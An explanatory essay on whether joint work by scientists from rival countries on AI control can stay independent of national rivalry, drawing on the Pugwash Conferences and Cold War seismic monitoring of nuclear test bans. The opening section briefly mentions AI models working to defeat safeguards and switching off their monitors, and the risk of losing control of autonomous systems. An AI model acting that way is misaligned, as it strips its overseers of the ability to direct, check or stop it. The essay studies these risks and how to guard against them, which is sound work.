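# Can Scientist-Led International Cooperation on AI Control Stay Independent of National Rivalry?

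## What independence means for scientists from rival countries

Scientists from hostile states have cooperated on dangerous technology since the 1950s, when American, Soviet and other physicists began meeting privately to discuss nuclear weapons. Researchers from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere now hold similar talks and write joint reports on AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems under human direction, such as testing, monitoring, containment and the ability to stop them. Their governments treat AI as a contest for economic and military advantage, and a few companies own most of the leading systems. Even an honest scientist in such a group may depend on a job, grant or visa that someone else can withdraw. Earlier cases offer some evidence on whether cooperation under these conditions can stay independent.

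### Why rivals might want the same methods

Some researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even when a model is working to defeat them. The broad sense also includes ordinary testing before release, monitoring afterwards and procedures for shutting a system down. All of these aim to prevent loss of control, meaning that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

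A state that lost control of its own AI system would probably suffer first, but its rivals would have little protection, since software that can act over the internet can reach other countries. Control methods are not specific to one country either, so a test that catches a model switching off its monitor should work about as well on a Chinese model as on an American one. No country has enough of these methods yet. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, presented its first report in July 2026. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable control methods lag behind, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

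Agreeing on control also requires less of governments than agreeing on AI safety in general. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the London think tank Chatham House, contrasts the rights-based approach of Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union with that of China, which more explicitly defines AI risks in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. It predicts that states will never fully agree on one definition of safety. They may not need to, because two governments can disagree about what a chatbot may tell people about politics and both still want to be able to turn it off.

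The common interest has limits, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a more dependable weapon, and a government may see better control as part of its lead over rivals. Deciding which results rivals can share without strengthening each other's armed forces is a separate problem.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Private talks are the least demanding kind of cooperation. In what diplomats call "track two" talks, influential people from rival states meet without the power to commit their governments. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs, are the classic case, and Chinese and Western AI scientists have held comparable meetings since 2023. Participants can say things that an official could not, and nobody has to act on what they say.

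When scientists from rival countries develop methods together, both sides can use them. Seismologists from East and West worked out how to tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Their work helped make it possible to verify a test ban, meaning that each side could check by technical means whether the other was keeping the agreement. The nearest equivalents for AI are shared research on control and joint tests by AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

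In a shared laboratory, states pool money, staff and equipment. People who want one for AI usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as the model. In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research to inform governments and run no experiments of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, a separate review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, do it for AI.

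Governments can interfere with private talks, assessments and laboratories in different ways. A government that opposes private talks can refuse its scientists permission to travel. To distort an assessment, it needs some power over the authors or the text. It can severely weaken a laboratory just by withdrawing funding.

### Capture and other failures

A scientific body is independent of a government, company or funder to the extent that this party cannot change who sits on the body, what it studies or what it concludes. Independence is therefore always relative to a particular party. A group might be well protected from both the US and Chinese governments, for example, and still rely on one company for every model it tests. Public money ends a body's independence only if the funder can use it to steer the results.

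The opposite of independence is capture, in which a state, company or funder gains enough influence over a scientific body to shape its membership, agenda or findings in its own interest. States tend to do this through appointments, staff posts and rights of approval. Companies can do it by controlling access to their models. The owner of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, decides which outsiders may examine it, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. Testers who will need access again therefore have a reason to be lenient.

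Company leaders also have unusually direct access to heads of government. Tanner and colleagues describe how France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to the G7 summit in June 2026. They also describe a new AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include presidents, prime ministers and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither the summit nor the commission is a scientific body, so neither is a case of capture. But if a scientist's findings displease one of these firms, its executives can complain directly to a head of government.

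Corporate and national interests can also coincide. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urges readers to take a warning from the American developer Anthropic seriously, but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching US laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. On this view, an accurate warning can still serve the interests of whoever issues it, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

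Three other failures are easy to confuse with capture. Exclusion means that scientists never take part. A panel without Chinese members has not necessarily fallen under American influence, because the Chinese government may have kept its scientists at home or the organisers may never have invited them. Self-censorship means that scientists take part but leave things out without being ordered to. A researcher might drop a paragraph about a military programme because a grant is up for renewal, and outsiders can hardly prove the omission because they never see the paragraph. Irrelevance means that a group succeeds in staying independent of every government, but no minister reads its careful report.

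Politicians can also misuse findings that nobody has tampered with. Chatham House warned that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or even blame supposedly independent experts, and that some scientists have political biases of their own. It was still hopeful that scientist-led exchanges could make AI safety less political, and cited the IPCC and the interim International AI Safety Report, which had contributors from 30 countries. These examples show that scientists from rival states can finish a document together, but they are weaker evidence that politics stayed out, because governments were involved in both.

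### Five questions to ask of any such body

Charters, budgets and the record of past disputes usually contain the answers to these.

1. Who chooses the members? Governments may nominate them, organisers may invite them, or existing members may elect new ones. Many bodies ask members to serve in a personal capacity, as individual experts and not as representatives of a government or employer. That helps less if the member's university answers to a ministry.
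2. Who pays? A body with one large funder is easier to threaten than a body with twenty small ones. It also matters whether the money arrives yearly or for a long term, and whether the same funder supports the members' own research.
3. Who can alter or block findings? Under line-by-line approval, government delegates must agree to each sentence of a report's summary. A company may insist on reading test results before publication. A secretariat, the permanent staff that organises a body's work and often drafts or edits its documents, can change a text without any vote.
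4. Who holds the equipment, data or models? For AI the answer is lopsided. The United States has roughly 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. Scientists who want to run a large experiment will mostly need the consent of an owner in one of two countries.
5. What happens when a major state objects or leaves? Some bodies collapse and others carry on with less authority. The mere possibility of departure gives a state leverage, so the question matters even while everyone is still at the table. It is a live one for the UN panel, which the United States opposed.

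The answers don't add up to a score. One veto over findings can undo careful arrangements for membership and money.

### How expert advice gains influence

Independence would matter little if governments ignored experts. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) set out the conditions under which governments listen. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim.

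Haas argues that a government turns to experts when it understands a problem too poorly to know where its own interests lie. By explaining the problem's causes and consequences, the experts influence what the government wants. Some of them then take posts in ministries and international agencies, where their view becomes routine. If members of the same expert community do this in several countries, national policies can converge even though no country has out-bargained another. In the same issue of the journal *International Organization*, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the superpowers, tracing how a community of American strategists developed the concept of nuclear arms control and how that concept spread to the Soviet side.

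Haas also offered a way to tell such a community from an interest group. The experts would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would stay in it.

In Haas's account, experts gain power largely by working inside government, but when scientists from rival countries do this, the other side will stop regarding them as independent. Governments can also choose which experts to consult, so influence may go to the community whose views already suit them. Researchers on AI control still disagree about how likely loss of control is and what evidence would settle the question, so they only partly have the shared beliefs and standards that Haas had in mind.

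In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003) studied efforts to apply science to environmental and development policy. They concluded that advice tends to influence action when the people concerned see it as credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate. Credible advice rests on adequate evidence and argument. Relevant advice answers a question that decision-makers have. Legitimate advice comes from a process that people regard as unbiased, respectful of their differing values and fair to opposing interests. The three qualities are tightly linked, and efforts to increase one often reduce another.

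The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of its first report because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. This choice helps the panel's credibility, and probably its legitimacy among 193 member states that want different things, but it makes the report less useful to ministers making policy decisions.

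Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to secure between rivals, because each side judges it separately. An American chair or a Shanghai headquarters may reassure one government and put off the other, however good the science is.

### The rivalry in December 2026

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, is still the most advanced that China can buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November Washington extended the controls to rented computing power, to stop Chinese firms from getting around them through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also imposes new licence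 requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Most of the signatories are low- and middle-income countries, and the emphasis is on development and technology transfer (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026).

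The two governments are also talking. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent had pressed for the channel before the summit, and his department, the Treasury, also helped write the November chip rule. That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. There Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Trump warned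 that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. The agreement does not appear in Xinhua's account, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its own G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only with American and Chinese support.

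## The Pugwash Conferences and private talks during the Cold War

On 9 July 1955, with both superpowers developing hydrogen bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out an appeal in London for scientists from East and West to meet and discuss how to avoid nuclear war. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and it became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Nine of the eleven signatories had Nobel Prizes. The signatories included both a firm anti-communist, Russell, and a communist, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, but only Leopold Infeld of Poland lived in the Eastern bloc.

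No Soviet scientist signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who replied that he would want to meet and edit the text first. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of archival studies of the early conferences, reports that the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party had approved that reply. The Party was therefore involved before the first conference took place.

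### From London to Nova Scotia

A Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting in London in August 1955, but a full conference took two more years to arrange. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organisational and political difficulties. In October 1956 Alexander Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, visited Russell in Wales to discuss the plan. Russell promised that participants would meet as scientists and leave disputed political questions off the agenda. He then asked what Topchiev thought about Hungary, where a revolution had begun two days earlier. Topchiev answered that he could hardly say, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. His reluctance to give a view without Soviet newspapers suggests that he would not have spoken only for himself about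 nuclear weapons.

The organisers had hoped to meet in India in January 1957, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had offered to pay for a conference in Monte Carlo, and the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for one in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. Russell's circle had rejected both offers because of their conditions. After Suez they accepted Eaton's, but insisted on keeping the conference separate from the other retreats he hosted there.

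Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. The Party's Central Committee had approved the Soviet delegation of Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

### How a conference worked

That December a five-member Continuing Committee took charge. Its members were Russell, Skobeltsyn, the British-based physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. In 1958 it grew to nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee chose the venue and programme and invited the guests, often on a personal recommendation. Nobody could apply or become a formal member, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next.

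Participants attended in a personal capacity, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. They circulated papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days in a comfortable hotel. Nobody was supposed to reveal who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and filled the spare hours with dinners, concerts and walks. After a conference, the committee sent the proceedings to participants and heads of government but kept them from the press, a policy it called "private but not secret".

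Participants then passed on what they had learned to contacts in their own governments. National groups supported this work at home, and there were ten of them by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. They had some autonomy but had to send the committee an annual report and a financial contribution. The committee repeatedly decided against registering as a non-governmental organisation, partly because some members feared that formal status would erode Pugwash's independence. Pugwash registered with the United Nations only in 1991.

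Under these rules, no government could remove a sentence from a Pugwash text. But most of what mattered at the conferences was said aloud, so a government that wanted control had more to gain from choosing who spoke.

### Soviet delegates and their instructions

Fabian Lüscher, who studied the Soviet group for Kraft and Sachse, found that the Communist Party controlled the Academy's choice of delegates and sent them abroad with written directives. In twelve pages of directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the Party told delegates to mobilise other scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. They were also to bring up Sputnik, the satellite whose launch a few months earlier had shown what Soviet rockets could do, and to maintain that civilian nuclear materials and installations endangered nobody. For the 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, the Party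 told delegates to rebut Western objections that a test ban would be hard to verify. Scientists might have been most useful on this technical question if they had been free to change their minds.

The third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, issued the Vienna Declaration, a public statement on war, weapons tests and the duties of scientists. Topchiev told the Academy afterwards that the Soviet view had prevailed over strong opposition to the wording. He may have been right, but he was writing for superiors who wanted to hear this. All such reports have the same problem. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the official statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the Soviet delegation's internal report described quarrels with the Americans from the start. The organisation had to look harmonious, while the delegates needed to convince the Party that they had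 defended its line.

Lüscher concludes that the Soviet scientists were loyal both to the Party and to their foreign colleagues. At Lac Beauport the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a small group of American and Soviet scientists discuss disarmament unofficially. Topchiev took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with the backing of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme. In their memorandum, they also asked for a general relaxation of East-West relations. The Party leadership approved the plan in June 1958. The first meeting took place in Moscow after the 1960 conference, and the talks grew into the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group.

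Western delegates could criticise their governments freely, but many had little access to them, while Soviet delegates had access but not that freedom. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Pugwash depended on it because the Soviet delegates, though the least independent, gave the West its most direct line to Soviet decision-makers. A Soviet physicist with no ties to the Party would have had nobody in the Kremlin to report to, and probably no permission to travel.

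### Washington and London change their minds

American and British officials at first suspected that the conferences were a communist front. Paul Rubinson's American chapter in Kraft and Sachse shows that such suspicions also cost Pugwash money, because American donors preferred less contentious causes. In 1959 the British government was still unsure what to make of the meetings. It then asked John Cockcroft of the UK Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. The Foreign Office supported two conferences in Britain in 1962, but by then it was also trying to influence who attended and what they said.

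Pugwash appealed to the United States because it included people who could speak to both sides. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to the Moscow conference and then joined President Kennedy's administration. Closer contact also brought restrictions, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). These advisers sat on the board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so the ban affected the people best placed to make such contacts useful.

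Rabinowitch welcomed Western government involvement in Pugwash. In 1959 he wrote to Rotblat that it could serve as an indirect channel between governments only if the "establishments" trusted it. He wanted strategists and official advisers at the private meetings, and thought the meetings could do without campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling. His plan would have left less room for scientists who opposed their own governments. He was probably right that officials would pay more attention to a group without such scientists.

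### Why Eaton's money became a problem

Eaton paid for all of the first two conferences. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff ran the office, and at Lac Beauport they and a British volunteer processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and proceedings. The Austrian government helped to fund the third conference, but the Americans still had to raise money for travel. They raised about $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The committee held the fourth conference, in Baden, without his help, and Rotblat thought poor organisation made it less effective. A few weeks later the scientists returned to Eaton's estate for the fifth conference.

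There is little sign that Eaton influenced the scientific discussions, but his public conduct was dangerous for Americans whose careers could suffer from any hint of communist sympathy. He praised Khrushchev, and on national television in 1958 he said that America's surveillance system was more extensive than Hitler's had been. In 1960 he accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. He also enjoyed talking to reporters, who often treated the scientists' conferences as his own.

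In the autumn of 1960 the committee's three American members, Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, publicly disowned him. They wrote that he had not initiated the conferences, had no say in their content, and could attend future ones only as a guest. The committee also decided that Royon should hand over her secretarial role, with Pavlichenko, who worked for the KGB, as her intended replacement.

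Carola Sachse, who reconstructed the dispute from the committee's papers, attributes the break largely to American anti-communism during a presidential election. The break reduced the organisation's dependence on one donor, but its purpose was mostly to make the organisation acceptable to officials in Washington. American nervousness also delayed the Moscow conference twice, from April to September and then to late November, as scientists turned down invitations or withdrew. They worried about how attending would look at home, so the US government did not have to forbid anyone to go.

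### The sealed stations of 1962

Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls Pugwash influential in achieving the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty limiting missile defences and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious, noting that participants avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, that many government files remain closed, and that it is unclear whether a private remark that later reaches a minister should count as influence.

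By 1962 negotiators for a nuclear test ban were stuck on underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on seismographs. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as potential spies. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed automatic seismic stations in sealed, tamper-proof containers. The host country would install the instruments and periodically send them to an international commission for checking, so no foreign staff would have to live beside them.

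The idea entered the official talks within weeks. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections and later came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, so it needed neither the inspections nor the sealed stations.

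This is good evidence that an idea from a private meeting could reach heads of government in about three months, but much weaker evidence that Pugwash brought about the treaty. It is also uncertain whether the six scientists were acting on their own. Soviet delegates who travelled with instructions are unlikely to have endorsed foreign-supervised instruments on Soviet soil without some idea of how Moscow would react. The Soviet government may have welcomed having an offer tested by people it could disown.

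Historians disagree about the wider effect. Sachse argues that personal contacts made at Pugwash, such as that between Wiesner and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, helped keep the test-ban effort going through the Berlin and Cuba crises. Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, including at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and so helped make a complete ban impossible. Both could be true, because scientists who wanted influence had to offer something their governments could accept, and in 1963 that did not include an end to all testing.

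### Persuading Moscow to limit missile defences

The argument over missile defence lasted far longer. American arms-control experts believed that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If one side built missile defences, the other might fear that its retaliation would fail and build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, a well-defended state might be tempted to strike first. Limiting defences could therefore make both countries safer.

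Most Soviet officials thought this perverse, because a defensive system killed nobody. They also disliked the underlying idea of a stable balance of terror, since official policy called for complete disarmament. In 1959 Topchiev sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended such a balance. Topchiev described the paper as an appeal to legalise nuclear weapons and to draw up "a cynical price list of cities" for mutual annihilation. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union, because editors would have had to attach a sharp criticism, which would have offended a useful contact.

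American scientists repeatedly argued for limits on missile defences. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made the case at the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, and their colleagues took it up in the smaller Soviet-American study group. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in June 1967, when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him. A year later the Soviet Union agreed to talks covering both offensive and defensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted each country to two defended sites.

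In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Soviet archives to argue that these exchanges helped change Soviet policy. One of his most valuable documents was a report written in 1972, the year of the treaty, by Mikhail Millionshchikov, then head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Evangelista and colleagues note that Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support. He was well informed, but he had good reason to claim credit.

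Between 1967 and 1972, the United States also decided to build its own defences, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and had technical problems. These pressures might have produced a treaty without the scientists' conferences, but they don't fully explain why Soviet officials came to accept an argument they had long found absurd. Years of discussion between physicists plausibly helped to change their minds. The case for the scientists' influence is stronger here than with the sealed stations because a government changed its view of its own interests, much as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict.

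The missile-defence talks are a less impressive case of independence. By 1967 the American scientists were urging their Soviet colleagues to accept limits on missile defence, which the US defence secretary also wanted. They seem to have believed in those limits, since Wiesner and others later opposed America's own missile-defence programme. But the view that American and Soviet experts shared suited both governments, because it let them keep their nuclear arsenals. Japanese Pugwash scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, objected in the 1960s that the American and Soviet delegates were taking deterrence as their starting point.

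Sceptics can argue that governments used Pugwash when it suited them, and that the scientists carried messages officials wanted to send but otherwise had little effect. The Soviet government valued the publicity and sent loyal delegates, and the British government became interested once it saw a benefit for itself. This account fits most of the evidence about who attended and when, but it fits less well with Topchiev's early support for Szilard's unofficial talks, which began as a scientist's idea and took two years to arrange.

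### Vietnam, Czechoslovakia and after

When US-Soviet relations worsened, the scientists had to decide how much to say about it. After Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, Topchiev urged the other committee members to speak out against US policy. Rabinowitch replied privately that he and his colleagues were unhappy about the setback, and stressed the need to keep the network together.

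The Vietnam War was a harder test because American forces were fighting a Soviet ally, but it also gave Pugwash one of its most direct diplomatic roles. In 1967 the French biologist Herbert Marcovich, a Pugwash member, and Raymond Aubrac, an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, travelled to Hanoi. Henry Kissinger, who knew Marcovich through Pugwash, then passed messages between the two men and Washington. The effort failed that autumn. The scientists' contacts helped the two governments explore terms but could not make either government accept them.

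In August 1968 Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms. Pugwash met in Nice a few weeks later and held its next annual conference in the Soviet Union. If Pugwash had insisted that Soviet scientists condemn the invasion, they would probably have stopped participating, and the group would have lost its main value. Czechoslovak scientists had much less reason to feel that the arrangement protected them, since their participation had long been subject to Soviet and Party control.

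Pugwash also continued without a major country, though it lost its channel to that country's government. Chinese scientists attended the early conferences but stopped coming after 1960, as relations between Beijing and Moscow broke down, and did not return until 1985.

In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian committee honoured their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics", a more modest claim than crediting them with particular treaties. Pugwash still holds conferences, and met in Hiroshima in November 2025, eighty years after the atomic bombing. Gardels compares Pugwash with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which a different organisation, the Safe AI Forum, runs.

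## Seismologists and the checking of nuclear test bans

The sealed stations that scientists proposed at Pugwash in 1962 were part of a much longer effort to detect other countries' underground nuclear tests. Seismologists from both blocs worked on the problem for almost forty years and ended up with a global monitoring network. This is the closest precedent for rivals who want to develop methods of AI control together. Each government had weapons secrets to protect, but each also needed a method that the other would accept. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites one part of this history, a US-Soviet experiment in 1988, as an example of cooperation despite intense rivalry.

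### How seismic waves reveal an explosion

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. Seismologists compare its arrival times at several stations to work out where the wave started.

Earthquakes also produce P-waves, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from a small nuclear test. In the 1950s experts hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations first moves down. Background noise can hide this first movement if the explosion is weak. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes start far deeper than people can drill.

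Estimating an explosion's size takes two steps. Seismologists first measure the height of the wave, correct for distance and express the result as a magnitude, on a scale where each whole unit means a wave ten times as large. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, the energy released, in kilotons of TNT. The conversion has the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

and seismologists find *a* and *b* from past explosions of known yield. Both depend on the rock around the bomb and the rock that the waves cross on their way out. In 1958 the experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test.

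### The Geneva experts and the new data

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks on a test ban. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but gave way. In July 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva for what became known as the Conference of Experts. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville described it as effectively a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

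Governments chose the scientists on both sides. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the Americans would need no political guidance, but Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the choice of delegates reflected the divisions in Washington. The American team had one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

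The experts had only one test to work from, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that a stricter standard would require about 650. William Penney, the head of the British team, suggested 160 to 170, and everyone accepted a system based on his figure. Penney thought it would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The experts did not settle who would decide whether to inspect the events it could not identify. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Western experts wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a case-by-case decision with a veto for each country.

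Who controlled the instruments mattered from the start. Western experts pointed out that swapping a few wires at a station could make an explosion look like an earthquake, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, and in January 1959 American negotiators announced that the new data made detection look much harder. They said the Geneva system would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but in November 1959 they sent their experts back to Geneva.

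The two delegations then fitted different lines to the measurements. The Americans used every reading and got M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. The Soviet experts left out the smaller explosions and the stations at distances where P-waves arrive unusually weak. They got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, the two formulas differ by only about half a unit of magnitude, but small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Inspectors would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from among 25,000 earthquakes a year under the American formula and 3,000 under the Soviet one.

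Soviet and American experts also argued about muffled explosions. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, had calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would make the surrounding rock flex instead of crushing it, which could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, presented the theory with Hans Bethe, who supported one. Soviet experts replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Their chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but doubted it would work in practice, whereas Barth describes a flat rejection.

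Barth concludes that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no sign that Washington had told its experts to stress disagreement, and no evidence in the official records that the Soviet experts disbelieved their own arguments. The data were so sparse that experts on each side could reach the conclusion their government preferred without obviously breaking the rules of their discipline. Still, Bethe defended a theory that weakened the case for a treaty he wanted, which suggests politics did not decide everything.

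Later research supported each side on some points. Experiments with chemical explosives showed that muffling works, though less well than the factor of 300 implied. But the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the figure had turned out to be about zero.

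Much of the better evidence came from research paid for by the US Defense Department, which increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold after the 1959 dispute. The programme included a worldwide network of about 125 standard instruments. By 1962 better data had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, which weakened the American case for frequent inspections. So a military funder did not always get findings that suited its negotiating position. The governments still controlled who met whom. During the final talks in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried to arrange for Frank Press, their delegation's only seismologist, to meet his Soviet counterparts, but were told that all of them were out of town or unavailable.

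### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973, after another meeting of experts in Geneva, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. Three years later, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts, which worked until 1996. Console, who represented Italy in the group from the beginning, gives an insider's account in *The GSE Story* (2025).

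Governments appointed the members, so they were not independent in the sense that Rotblat claimed for Pugwash. But the group's leaders came from smaller countries, with both chairmen from neutral Sweden and the scientific secretary from Norway. The group also had the narrow task of specifying a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. It did not negotiate a treaty or rule on whether anyone had broken one.

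The members divided seismic data into two levels. Level I consisted of a few numbers for each signal, such as arrival time and amplitude, which a station could send by telex. Level II consisted mainly of the full recordings, which stations would send on request. The group then tested its designs in three worldwide trials:

- In 1984 stations exchanged mainly Level I data, using the communication lines of the World Meteorological Organization.
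- In 1991 they also sent full recordings, by satellite. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the data, so neither superpower had sole charge of the analysis.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Arlington collected and analysed data continuously. More than 50 countries took part, and scientists from many of them worked at the centre.

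Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise the whole procedure without revealing anything about their weapons. This probably helped the work continue through the worst years of the early 1980s. The group adopted its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* unanimously in 1984. In a briefing, the CTBTO, which now runs the monitoring system, credits the group with keeping the idea of a complete ban alive when governments had little will to pursue it.

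A less flattering reading is that governments tolerated the group because it committed them to nothing. It had been meeting for 18 years when negotiations on a complete ban opened in 1994. Its work did not cause those negotiations, but it gave diplomats a tested design once they wanted one.

### One magnitude and two yields

Meanwhile, the superpowers had agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soon after the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service reported Soviet tests well over it.

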